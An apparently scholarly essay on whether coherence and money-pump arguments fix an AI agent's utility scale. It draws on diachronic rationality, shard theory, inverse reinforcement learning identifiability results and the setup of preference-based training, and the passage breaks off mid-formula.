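A money pump shows that an agent's preferences are inconsistent only if the agent has the same preferences at every trade. This assumption is called *preference stability*. Take Yudkowsky's diner, who paid a penny to swap her way from mushroom pizza back to mushroom. Write ≻₁, ≻₂ and ≻₃ for her preferences at the three trades. Her choices show that

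pineapple ≻₁ mushroom, onion ≻₂ pineapple, and mushroom ≻₃ onion.

Transitivity rules out this pattern if all three symbols stand for the same preferences, but it does not constrain how her preferences change over time. She may have ranked onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last through the second trade, and then stopped liking onion. That one change would explain all three trades without her ever having cyclic preferences.

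She is still a penny short. Both before and after changing her mind, she would rather have had the mushroom slice and the penny than the slice alone. So she wasted money, even though her change of mind means she didn't contradict herself.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single time, and that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function. He still expects very capable systems to keep theirs, because the better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more it loses if those goals change. But this reasoning applies to agents that already have a utility function and some control over whether it changes. During training, a system's developers have most of that control.

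### Whether rationality binds across times

Philosophers disagree about whether the diner has done anything irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls a requirement *synchronic* if it concerns how things should be at one time and *diachronic* if it concerns how they should be across times. He describes someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. This looks foolish, but it is hard to find a moment when the person violated a synchronic requirement.

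In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that rationality has any basic diachronic requirements, which are requirements on how a person's attitudes at different times fit together. He compares two cases. Fickle Frank, a physicist, switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times in a day, although he learns nothing new. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold a similar range of opinions. Most people would call Frank irrational but not the physicists at the conference. Hedden thinks this is because those physicists have different evidence from one another, while Frank's evidence stays the same. In his view, what you should believe now depends only on your present state of mind, and your past self has no more authority over you than another person with the same evidence.

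In one of his arguments, a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate should believe given her evidence without deciding whether either is the original woman. Duplication is routine for learned agents, since developers can run many copies of one model at once.

The main argument against Hedden is a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose a woman gives proposition E a probability of 1/2 and proposition H a probability of 3/4 given E. But if she learns E, she will give H a probability of only 0.65. A bookmaker offers her one cent to take bets 1 and 2 now. If E turns out to be true, he will offer her another cent to take bet 3. Her gains and losses in dollars, excluding the one-cent payments, are as follows.

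| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H are true | +25 | +5 | −35 | −5 |
| E is true, H is false | −75 | +5 | +65 | −5 |
| E is false | 0 | −5 | not offered | −5 |

Each bet is fair by her probabilities at the time, so the extra cent makes her accept. She loses about $5 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this is a prisoner's dilemma between the woman's earlier and later selves. In the usual version, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. We don't conclude that either prisoner is irrational, or that the pair is. To conclude that the woman is irrational, one must already assume that her two selves must coordinate when two people need not.

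A change of preference can produce the same structure. Suppose an agent prefers long reports on Monday and short ones on Tuesday, so it spends an hour on Monday lengthening a report and an hour on Tuesday cutting it back. Each edit is the better choice by that day's preferences, whatever the agent does on the other day. But by both days' preferences, it would be better to leave the report alone and save two hours.

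Hedden's opponents appeal to activities that take time. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a student who wants a degree and must choose a subject, then stay committed to it for years. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one diachronic requirement, which is to fill in the details of plans one has made only in outline.

Doody tries to explain why some losses over time seem irrational even if Hedden is right. Suppose you are on a game show and know that box A contains a ski trip and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. You then come to prefer skiing and take box A. On another show, you know only that your preferred holiday is probably in box B. You put the voucher there, learn that the holiday is in box A, and take that box. You lose the voucher both times, but only the first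 loss seems irrational. Doody attributes the difference to people's desire to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves. On the first show you could have hidden your change of preference by taking box B, but on the second no choice would have hidden your bad luck.

If Doody is right, our intuitions about money pumps are weak evidence that rationality constrains how an agent's choices fit together over time, and even weaker evidence when the agent has no reputation to protect. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to argue that a rational agent's choices need not be consistent over time.

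Hedden can still criticise Frank because, on Hedden's view, a body of evidence supports only one state of belief, so at most one of Frank's four opinions is rational. A rational agent's beliefs therefore stay the same as long as its evidence does, without any rule linking beliefs at different times. But this solution does not extend easily to preferences, because an agent's evidence would have to determine what it should want, and expected utility theory does not require that.

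For predicting what AI systems will do, the loss matters more than whether it was irrational. A developer who pays for the two wasted hours has a reason to retrain the agent even if each of its edits was rational. But this reason comes from the developer's preferences, which have to be more stable than the agent's.

### Three ways a choice can depend on context

An agent with stable preferences can choose differently in different contexts, because the context may be evidence about what will happen or part of what the agent values.

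Suppose a triage model assigns a utility of 0 to a wrong diagnosis, 1 to a referral and 4 to a correct diagnosis. To maximize expected utility, it should diagnose whenever its chance of being right is above 1/4. If that chance is 60% for patients with a rash and 20% for patients with chest pain, it should diagnose the first group and refer the second. This difference in behavior doesn't undermine the coherence argument, because the model's utilities are the same in both cases and expected utility already accounts for differences in probability. But an observer who doesn't know the model's probabilities might conclude that it values referrals more when a patient has chest pain.

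*Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, so that context is part of what she values. If the outcomes are "an apple on a weekday", "an apple at the weekend" and so on, one utility function covers all of them. A fruit seller could charge her a penny to swap an orange for an apple on Friday and another penny to swap an apple for an orange on Saturday, but she would have got what she wanted on both days. The coherence argument still applies to her, but it is harder to use, because showing that she is wasting money requires trades that bring her back to an outcome she regards as the same, and every distinction she draws between days makes such trades rarer.

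Now suppose that on Tuesday a shopper orders fruit for Saturday. She chooses apples, although she knows she will want oranges by Saturday, because on Tuesday she thinks apples are better to eat on any day. On Saturday she pays to exchange the apples for oranges. Her preference has changed, because on Tuesday she ranked having an apple on Saturday above having an orange that day, and on Saturday she ranks it below. The coherence argument applies to her preferences on each day separately, but to apply to both days together it needs a diachronic requirement or someone else who minds the loss.

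Advance orders help to distinguish the last two cases, because a person whose tastes take the day into account would order oranges for Saturday. The test is imperfect, since, as *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* notes, someone who wants apples today may also order the wrong fruit for tomorrow because she is mistaken about what she will want then.

The multiplier between coding and triage is like the weekday apples example. A full pass in coding and a correct diagnosis in triage are different outcomes, so an agent can give them any relative weight and still have stable preferences. The scale becomes unstable only if the agent weighs the same pair of improvements differently at different times, for example by giving code more weight whenever it is coding.

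### Whether any behaviour counts as coherent

If outcomes can include the context, they can also include everything that has happened so far. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any behaviour then maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if the agent takes action a after the full history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible utility at every step, and any other behaviour gets less. This works for a chess champion and for a robot that twitches on the floor. So, Shah argues, learning that a system maximises expected utility does not tell us that it pursues goals, let alone dangerous ones.

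Such a utility function also has no definite scale. For a model that answers separate prompts, replacing the 1 with any positive number, even a different number for each prompt, does not change which answers are best.

Ngo reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the outcomes are. They could be *world-trajectories*, meaning complete histories of the universe. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller may simply like histories in which they travel in a circle, even though the trip seems clearly wasteful. If outcomes are world-trajectories, no series of choices is inconsistent, because some utility function always ranks the actual history highest.

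The other possibility is that outcomes are *world-states*, or snapshots of the universe at one moment. Paying to go in a circle now looks inconsistent, because the traveller ends up in the same place with less money. Ngo raises two difficulties:

- This reading excludes some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether this has happened, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false.
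- The traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the journey. If such details can matter without limit, no series of choices is inconsistent on this reading either.

In practice, people ignore most details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But no theorem determines which details to ignore. Ngo concludes that anyone arguing from coherence has to group outcomes by the features that humans find important, and that it would be better to ask directly whether a system is goal-directed. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he still endorsed the essay's general argument.

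For a learned agent, the objection is strongest when the prompts are separate. Suppose a model answers questions carefully in English but carelessly when the same questions are in French. One can always say that it values careful answers only in English, and its answers will not contradict this. Evidence against this claim would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal workings or what it does when it can choose the language.

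### Internal preferences and simple utility functions

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely than others. Grace also argues that an agent may be incoherent even if a utility function fits its behaviour, because its preferences are facts about what produces the behaviour, and those preferences may conflict with one another.

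In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7, which adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program chooses by weighing a better membership against money, and gives them different weights in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though its choices could also be described as a preference for this exact sequence of deals. If it notices the waste and can change itself, it probably will, and its behaviour will change.

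Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim, and neither will give way. We expect the second car to drive off once that couple settles the argument. Similarly, two agents that behave alike today may behave differently later if only one of them has a conflict to resolve.

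This reply works only if something inside the agent can properly be called a preference. Grace accepts that it isn't obvious what that would be, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that only tends to behave in certain ways. She also doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, since humans still have Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply turns the triviality problem into an empirical question about how learned agents make their choices.

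Another answer to Shah is to allow only simple utility functions. His function for the twitching robot has to list what the robot does after every possible history, so it is as long as a description of the behaviour and predicts nothing more. The goal "checkmate the opponent", by contrast, is short and helps predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has yet seen. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that a system worth modelling as a utility maximiser will also seem goal-directed.

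A preference for simple utility functions makes the claim about AI systems informative, but no coherence theorem implies that preference, so we need a separate reason to think that training produces agents with simple utility functions. Simplicity is also a poor guide to how utilities in different contexts compare. For example, the simplest way to combine coding and triage may be to add the two scores with equal weight. But the coding score could be either the number of tests passed or the percentage passed. Both are simple, and the choice between them changes how much coding counts relative to triage.

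### A coherence theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell answer the triviality objection by restricting what the agent can value. Their essay *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that acts in a series of steps up to a final time T. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action based on that state and the time. The state and action together determine the next state, with no randomness. Most importantly, the value of a policy depends only on the final state it reaches.

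If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal *only* in this trivial case, and they are exactly the ones whose choices reveal inconsistent preferences linking all the final states.

Suppose the state is a program's condition (broken, partly working or fully working), and the agent can change it to any other condition at each step. If the agent always leaves the program as it is, it chooses broken over fully working when the program is broken, and fully working over broken when the program is fully working. Both choices can be optimal only if the two conditions are equally valuable. The same is true of every other pair, so the agent can't be maximising anything that depends on the program's final condition.

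The general proof runs as follows:

1. Write V[S, t] for the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from state S at time t. It equals the highest V[S′, t + 1] among the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value available.
2. Suppose that from one state the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state, at the same time, it moves to B when it could have moved to A. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as valuable as B, and B at least as valuable as A, so they are equal.
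3. The value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. These two final states must therefore be equally valuable.
4. Such equalities form chains. If final state X must equal Y, and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. If the chains connect all the final states, only uniform values make the policy optimal.
5. If they don't, the final states fall into two or more groups. The policy's remaining choices never rank these groups in a cycle. One can therefore number the groups in an order that fits the choices, and the policy is optimal for those numbers.

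Wentworth and Lorell stress that the proof uses no trades or adversaries. An agent that wants to affect a distant final state can waste effort without anyone exploiting it. They also think the result extends to agents that are nearly optimal, in which case the inconsistently ranked states must have nearly equal values.

The theorem depends on rewarding only final states. If earlier steps can also be rewarded, one can choose rewards large enough to make any policy optimal, as Shah did. The theorem is therefore most informative about agents that make many choices now for the sake of something later, such as a model that makes a hundred edits before anyone runs the tests. It is less informative about a model that answers a single question and values the answer itself.

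Even for the model with a hundred edits, the theorem yields only ordinal values. When actions have no random results, a policy is optimal if it always reaches the best final state available, so only the ranking of the states matters. If results could be random, it would also matter how much better one state is than another. Wentworth and Lorell think this randomness would be easy to add, but say their proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

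The theorem also assumes stable preferences, because it applies the same final values to every step of a policy. It constrains the relative value of two final states only if the agent's choices connect them. If the agent never reaches a point from which it could finish either a patch or a diagnosis, and no chain of other choices links the two, the theorem doesn't determine their relative value.

### Contextual influences and shard theory

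Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is the hypothesis that training gradually produces a collection of influences, called *shards*, instead of a single utility function. Each shard affects the learner's decisions only in some contexts. Shards form because a reward strengthens the internal processes that led to the rewarded action, which makes those processes more active in similar situations later. For example, a model might acquire one shard that strongly influences it towards passing tests when it is given code, and another that strongly influences it towards caution when it is given a patient's symptoms.

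*Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions roughly maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. The essay argues that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent, and that their values are better understood as contextual influences on their decisions. It presents this as low-confidence speculation, and its evidence comes from evolved animals, so it is at best suggestive about AI systems.

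A small model shows why contextual influences need not add up to one utility function. Suppose an agent has two influences, one towards speed and one towards care. In each context it chooses the option with the highest value of

w₁(x) · speed + w₂(x) · care,

where the weights depend on the context x. Let the weights be 3 and 1 when it writes a prototype, and 1 and 3 when it writes software for a pacemaker. In each context the agent has a perfectly good utility function, but its exchange rates differ, so no single function of speed and care produces both.

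A function of speed, care and context does produce these preferences. Whether the influences add up therefore depends on how one describes the outcomes. If care in a pacemaker is a different good from care in a prototype, the agent has no conflict to resolve, but if the agent regards them as the same good, it can suffer the same kind of loss as the agent that traded code reviews for computing time.

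A common reply to shard theory is that an agent capable of reflection would notice such losses and reconcile its influences. It might plan both projects together and settle on one rate for trading speed against care. This is plausible for a system that plans across tasks, and it fits what Grace describes, since the conflict is among the agent's own motives. But the rate it settles on may depend on the context in which it reflects. Its influence towards care will be stronger if it plans while working on the pacemaker than if it plans while working on the prototype. Grace notes that there may be no well-defined right way to correct inconsistent preferences, and that the result may depend on how the agent is built.

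### What the pressure towards coherence determines

Grace lists three sources of this pressure: the agent may want to correct itself, the process that creates it may favour consistency, and consistent agents may have an advantage over inconsistent ones. All three give reasons to remove waste, but they may not lead to a particular utility scale.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky counts six consistent ways to rank the three pizza toppings, and his argument doesn't favour any of them. Cardinal scales can be combined in infinitely many consistent ways. An agent with a separate scale for each of ten tasks needs nine ratios to put them all on one scale, and any constant positive values will do, as with the single multiplier between coding and triage.

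In Grace's example, an agent has no settled exchange rate for red balls when each trades for between 10 and 15 blue balls. It might sell a red ball for 11 blue ones and later buy one for 14, losing 3 blue balls. She expects such an agent to end up valuing a red ball at about 12 blue ones, and not to develop an entirely new desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. This seems right, but the figure of 12 comes from the agent's initial preferences. Fixing the value at 10.5, 14 or even 100 would prevent the loss just as well.

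The pressure also weakens as the agent becomes more consistent. If its prices for a red ball vary between 10 and 15 blue balls, it can lose up to 5 blue balls each time it sells a red one and buys it back, but if they vary only between 12 and 12.1, it can lose at most 0.1. At some point the remaining loss is too small to be worth finding and correcting, so we should expect even an agent that is good at correcting itself to keep a narrow range of prices.

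An agent's preferences may look more precise to outside observers than they are. In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader suggested that, for safety, it may not matter whether an agent has complete preferences or only acts as if it does once it has picked a plan. That is a fair point about any single run, but it doesn't cover a second copy of the agent, which may pick a different plan.

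Selection can produce a definite scale, but it does so by rewarding some results more than others. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. A replicator wastes energy going round this cycle, so consistent reflexes have an advantage. Now suppose that a replicator needs both food and shelter, and that a unit of shelter adds as many offspring as two units of food. Replicators that trade the two at that rate will leave more descendants than those that consistently trade them at some other rate. Both kinds are consistent, so the first kind's advantage comes from how food and shelter affect reproduction.

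Developers can have the same effect on an agent that is already consistent. Grace describes an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. It has no internal reason to change, because it treats a red ball on Tuesday as a different thing. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have. The owner therefore has a reason to change the agent, and if she does, it will probably end up with her price. But she can give it only the prices she applies herself. If she assesses its coding and its triage separately, her corrections may make it consistent within each task without setting an exchange rate between them.

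## What a trained policy's behaviour reveals about its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect a numerical reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function it seems to pursue. Researchers use it to study animals, copy skilled behaviour and work out what people want. The same mathematics applies to learned agents, and it shows how much of a utility scale an observer could recover from unlimited observations.

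The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the environment's *dynamics*. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. The *return* of a whole history is

R₀ + γ·R₁ + γ²·R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. States play the part of contexts.

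### One-step tasks and linked tasks

If every task ends after one action, a policy that is optimal for the reward r(x, y) is also optimal for a(x)·r(x, y) + b(x), for any a(x) > 0 and b(x) that depend only on the context x, so the policy's behaviour reveals nothing more about a(x).

This changes when an action in one context affects what the agent can do in the next. Suppose a model codes first and then does triage in the same session. Getting a full pass takes so long that the model can then only refer the patient, while settling for a partial pass leaves time for a correct diagnosis. Let the rewards be the earlier utilities (3 for a full pass, 2 for a partial pass, 4 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a referral), and let γ be 0.9.

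| Plan | Return | Return with coding rewards multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pass, then referral | 3 + 0.9·1 = 3.9 | 15 + 0.9·1 = 15.9 |
| Partial pass, then correct diagnosis | 2 + 0.9·4 = 5.6 | 10 + 0.9·4 = 13.6 |

Rescaling the coding rewards can change which action is optimal while the model is coding. If those rewards are multiplied by k, a full pass gains k now and loses 0.9·3 = 2.7 later, so an optimal agent chooses the partial pass when k is below 2.7. Its choice of patch therefore limits how large the coding rewards can be relative to the diagnosis rewards, even though it was never asked to compare a patch with a diagnosis.

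The limit is 3γ, where the discount factor γ reflects how far ahead the agent looks, so an observer who doesn't know γ learns only how k compares with 3γ. A model that ignores triage while it is coding will always go for the full pass, and an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would wrongly conclude from this that k is at least 2.7.

Observing the agent under several dynamics narrows the range. Suppose the model still has a probability q of reaching a correct diagnosis after a full pass, and otherwise refers the patient. It then loses only 2.7·(1 − q) in triage, on average, by making the full pass. If the model makes a partial pass when q is 0.5 but a full pass when q is 0.7, then k lies between 0.81 and 1.35. Testing more values of q would narrow this range further, just as varying the chance of Cardiff located Bangkok on the traveller's scale.

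Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report a general result of this kind by Amin and Singh. Observing optimal behaviour under every possible dynamics would determine the reward function up to an added constant and a positive factor, the usual freedom in a cardinal utility. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments also reduces the ambiguity for one type of noisy agent. In practice, the agent also has to detect that the dynamics have changed. If the model in the example doesn't detect that q has risen to 0.7, its choice of a partial pass is weak evidence about k.

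### What each kind of observation leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even an unlimited amount.

One such change is *potential shaping*. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ(s) = 0 for any state in which the process has ended, and set

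R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If Φ is 10 for triage and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, entering triage adds 9. Leaving one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of entry. Over a whole history, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent cannot change. In a one-step task the formula reduces to R − Φ(s), where −Φ(s) is the free shift b(x). When tasks are linked, adding a constant to every triage reward can change behaviour, because the agent may go out of its way to reach triage. Such a shift is harmless only if a matching amount is subtracted on entry.

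*Redistribution* changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average. Suppose a patch has an even chance of passing its tests. Rewarding a pass with 4 and a failure with 0 gives an average of 2, and so does the reverse, so the agent is equally willing to submit the patch under either reward. But if the chance of passing rises to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in one environment can therefore be almost arbitrary wherever another environment's dynamics differ.

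The last main change, *positive scaling*, multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The table shows which changes to the reward each kind of data cannot rule out. In the comparisons, someone judges which of two complete histories is better.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal, including all three changes above |
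| Noisily optimal policy, noise level known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of histories, noise level known | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of histories | At least that form of shaping, and positive scaling |
| Preferences between lotteries over histories | That form of shaping, and positive scaling |

In the last three rows, the rewards for steps that can never occur can also take any value. Redistribution does not appear in these rows because a history includes the next state, so someone comparing histories can tell a patch that passed from one that failed.

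Optimal policies leave the most open. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward function R′ keeps the same actions optimal exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γ·Ψ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Here E is the average over possible next states S′, and Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new rewards. The condition requires the rejected actions to be worse but doesn't say by how much. In the coding example, every multiplier below 2.7 satisfies it.

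Comparing fragments of histories can reveal more about the reward than comparing complete histories. If the noise level is known, noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step, including its zero point, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. Noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's overall scale. In some environments they determine everything else, while in others any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero leaves the comparisons unchanged.

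### Why noisy choices reveal more

An optimal agent chooses the partial pass whether it is better by 0.01 or by 1,000. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent sometimes chooses a worse action, but does so less often the worse the action is. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and a higher β means less noise. This is the earlier model of choice frequencies, with β as the sensitivity. The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal β times the difference in their values, so the frequency of mistakes measures the size of that difference.

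How much an agent's mistakes reveal about the strength of its preferences depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If a model picks the worse option 5% of the time whatever the stakes, an observer can't infer from its mistakes how strongly it prefers the better one. Systematic mistakes are worse, because an observer who assumes that mistakes are random will misread them as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any method that assumes Boltzmann noise will misinterpret an agent that repeats the same suboptimal action.

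The observer also needs to know the noise level β to determine the reward's overall scale, just as they needed to know the sensitivity before. Without knowing β, they can still recover the *relative* scale of linked contexts, but only if β is the same in all of them.

Suppose the model's log-odds are 3 for a correct diagnosis over a referral and 1.7 for the partial pass over the full pass. The rewards for the diagnosis and the referral differ by 3, so β is 1 in triage. In coding, the partial pass has a reward advantage of 2.7 − k, where k is the multiplier. If β is also 1 in coding, that advantage is 1.7 and k is 1. If β is 2 in coding, the advantage is 0.85 and k is 1.85. Every positive k below 2.7 fits some value of β, which is the same range that a perfect chooser's behaviour would leave open.

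An *entropy-regularised* agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of its choices. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the weight on this bonus and the dynamics are fixed, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to steps that have zero probability. Their proof extends earlier results for finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. Redistribution does not arise because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. They also show that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in estimating the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

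An observer can use the theorem to find which reward function fits an agent of this type, but not to check whether the agent is of this type. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that almost any policy that chooses at random is exactly optimal for the regularised objective if the reward for each action is w times the logarithm of its probability, where w is the weight on entropy. If a model produces a full pass nine times as often as a partial one, this construction makes the reward for the full pass higher by w·log 9, or about 2.2w. The result is similar to Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The construction also puts coding and triage on one scale, but only because it uses the same w for both.

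### Agents that discount in other ways

Most work in this field assumes exponential discounting, in which the weight on a reward shrinks by the same factor γ at each step. *Hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for a positive constant k, seems to fit people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying and exercising is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

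The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles this reversal. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership. All three have the same reward function and discount rule but plan differently.

The naive agent pays for a membership and never uses it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the agent likes buying memberships at least as much as going straight home. The agent's reward function stays the same, but its preferences between plans change, so money-pump arguments that assume stable preferences do not apply to it directly.

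Even an observer who knew exactly how a hyperbolic agent planned might not be able to predict what it would do if it began to discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to all three types and consider environments in which every history ends within a fixed number of steps. They prove that in nearly every such environment, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's discount rule and the exponential one give the same weight to a reward one step away.

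### Identifying the reward and the planner together

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced a given policy. Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because one possible planner produces the observed policy from every reward function.

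A program that wins at chess can be described as valuing winning and picking the moves that lead to the most reward, or as valuing losing and picking the moves that lead to the least. The moves are the same under both descriptions, because the second reverses both the reward and the planner. Watching more games would not show which description is right, even if the rules were different, provided that both reversals still applied.

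The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs. They show that three strange explanations of any policy are close to the simplest possible:

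- The planner ignores rewards and always produces this policy, and every reward is 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

They then argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to state how far each bias distorts each decision, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. Behaviour alone doesn't separate biases from tastes. They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational planning, and that observers cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour.

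The last part of the argument is a conjecture, and the weakest part. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour may be very complex and still be the shortest one, if people really do act by planning towards goals. The same reasoning would seem to undermine physics. One can describe the history of the universe with a law that simply lists every event, but physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. This reply has some force against the three strange explanations, since all of them may have to include a description of the policy that is itself shortest when written in terms of goals. It has less force against the reversed pair, which is only a few symbols longer, because changing the programming language can alter the lengths by more than that.

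We can predict an agent's behaviour without separating its reward from its planner as long as the agent stays the same. But coherence arguments concern what happens as agents become more capable, which usually means giving the same goals to a better planner. The two descriptions of the chess program then lead to opposite predictions. A better planner will make the program win more often if it values winning, but will make it lose if it values losing and has been winning because its planner is perverse.

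One could also assume that a very capable agent plans almost perfectly, which rules out the reversed planner and lets us use the results for optimal policies again. But the coherence argument is supposed to establish that agents will plan well towards a consistent goal, so behaviour interpreted under this assumption cannot be independent evidence for the argument. Optimal behaviour also reveals less about the scale than noisy behaviour does. Learning the planner from data instead has proved difficult. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe an experiment that learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical problems.

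The multiplier between coding and triage raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose a model always acts as if coding rewards were multiplied by 5. It may value coding that much, or it may have a multiplier of 1 and a planner that gives coding rewards five times their proper weight. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour under all dynamics, including those that would otherwise identify k exactly. The behaviour is a mistake by the model's own standards only if the second description is right, in which case a better planner would correct it.

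Besides observing a learned agent's behaviour, its developers can examine its internals, and they know how they trained it. This evidence might show, for example, whether the model computes one set of values for outcomes and then distorts them when it chooses. But someone would still have to decide which internal quantity counts as the reward and which as part of the planner.

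## What training signals say about strength of preference

A training reward isn't necessarily the agent's own utility. It is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters. A model rewarded for passing tests may come to value passing tests, something that usually goes with passing them, or nothing at all. But if the reward signal is the same whether a triage gain matters as much as a coding gain or a hundred times as much, the model can't learn the difference from that signal, though it could have learned it elsewhere, such as from the human text used in its first stage of training.

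### Comparisons between responses

Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. The usual method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes, starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*. This is the earlier model of choice frequencies with the sensitivity fixed at 1. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the log-odds that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ are r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any number f(x) to all the rewards for a prompt leaves these odds unchanged. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such judgments and then train the language model to maximise

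E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy for this objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x),

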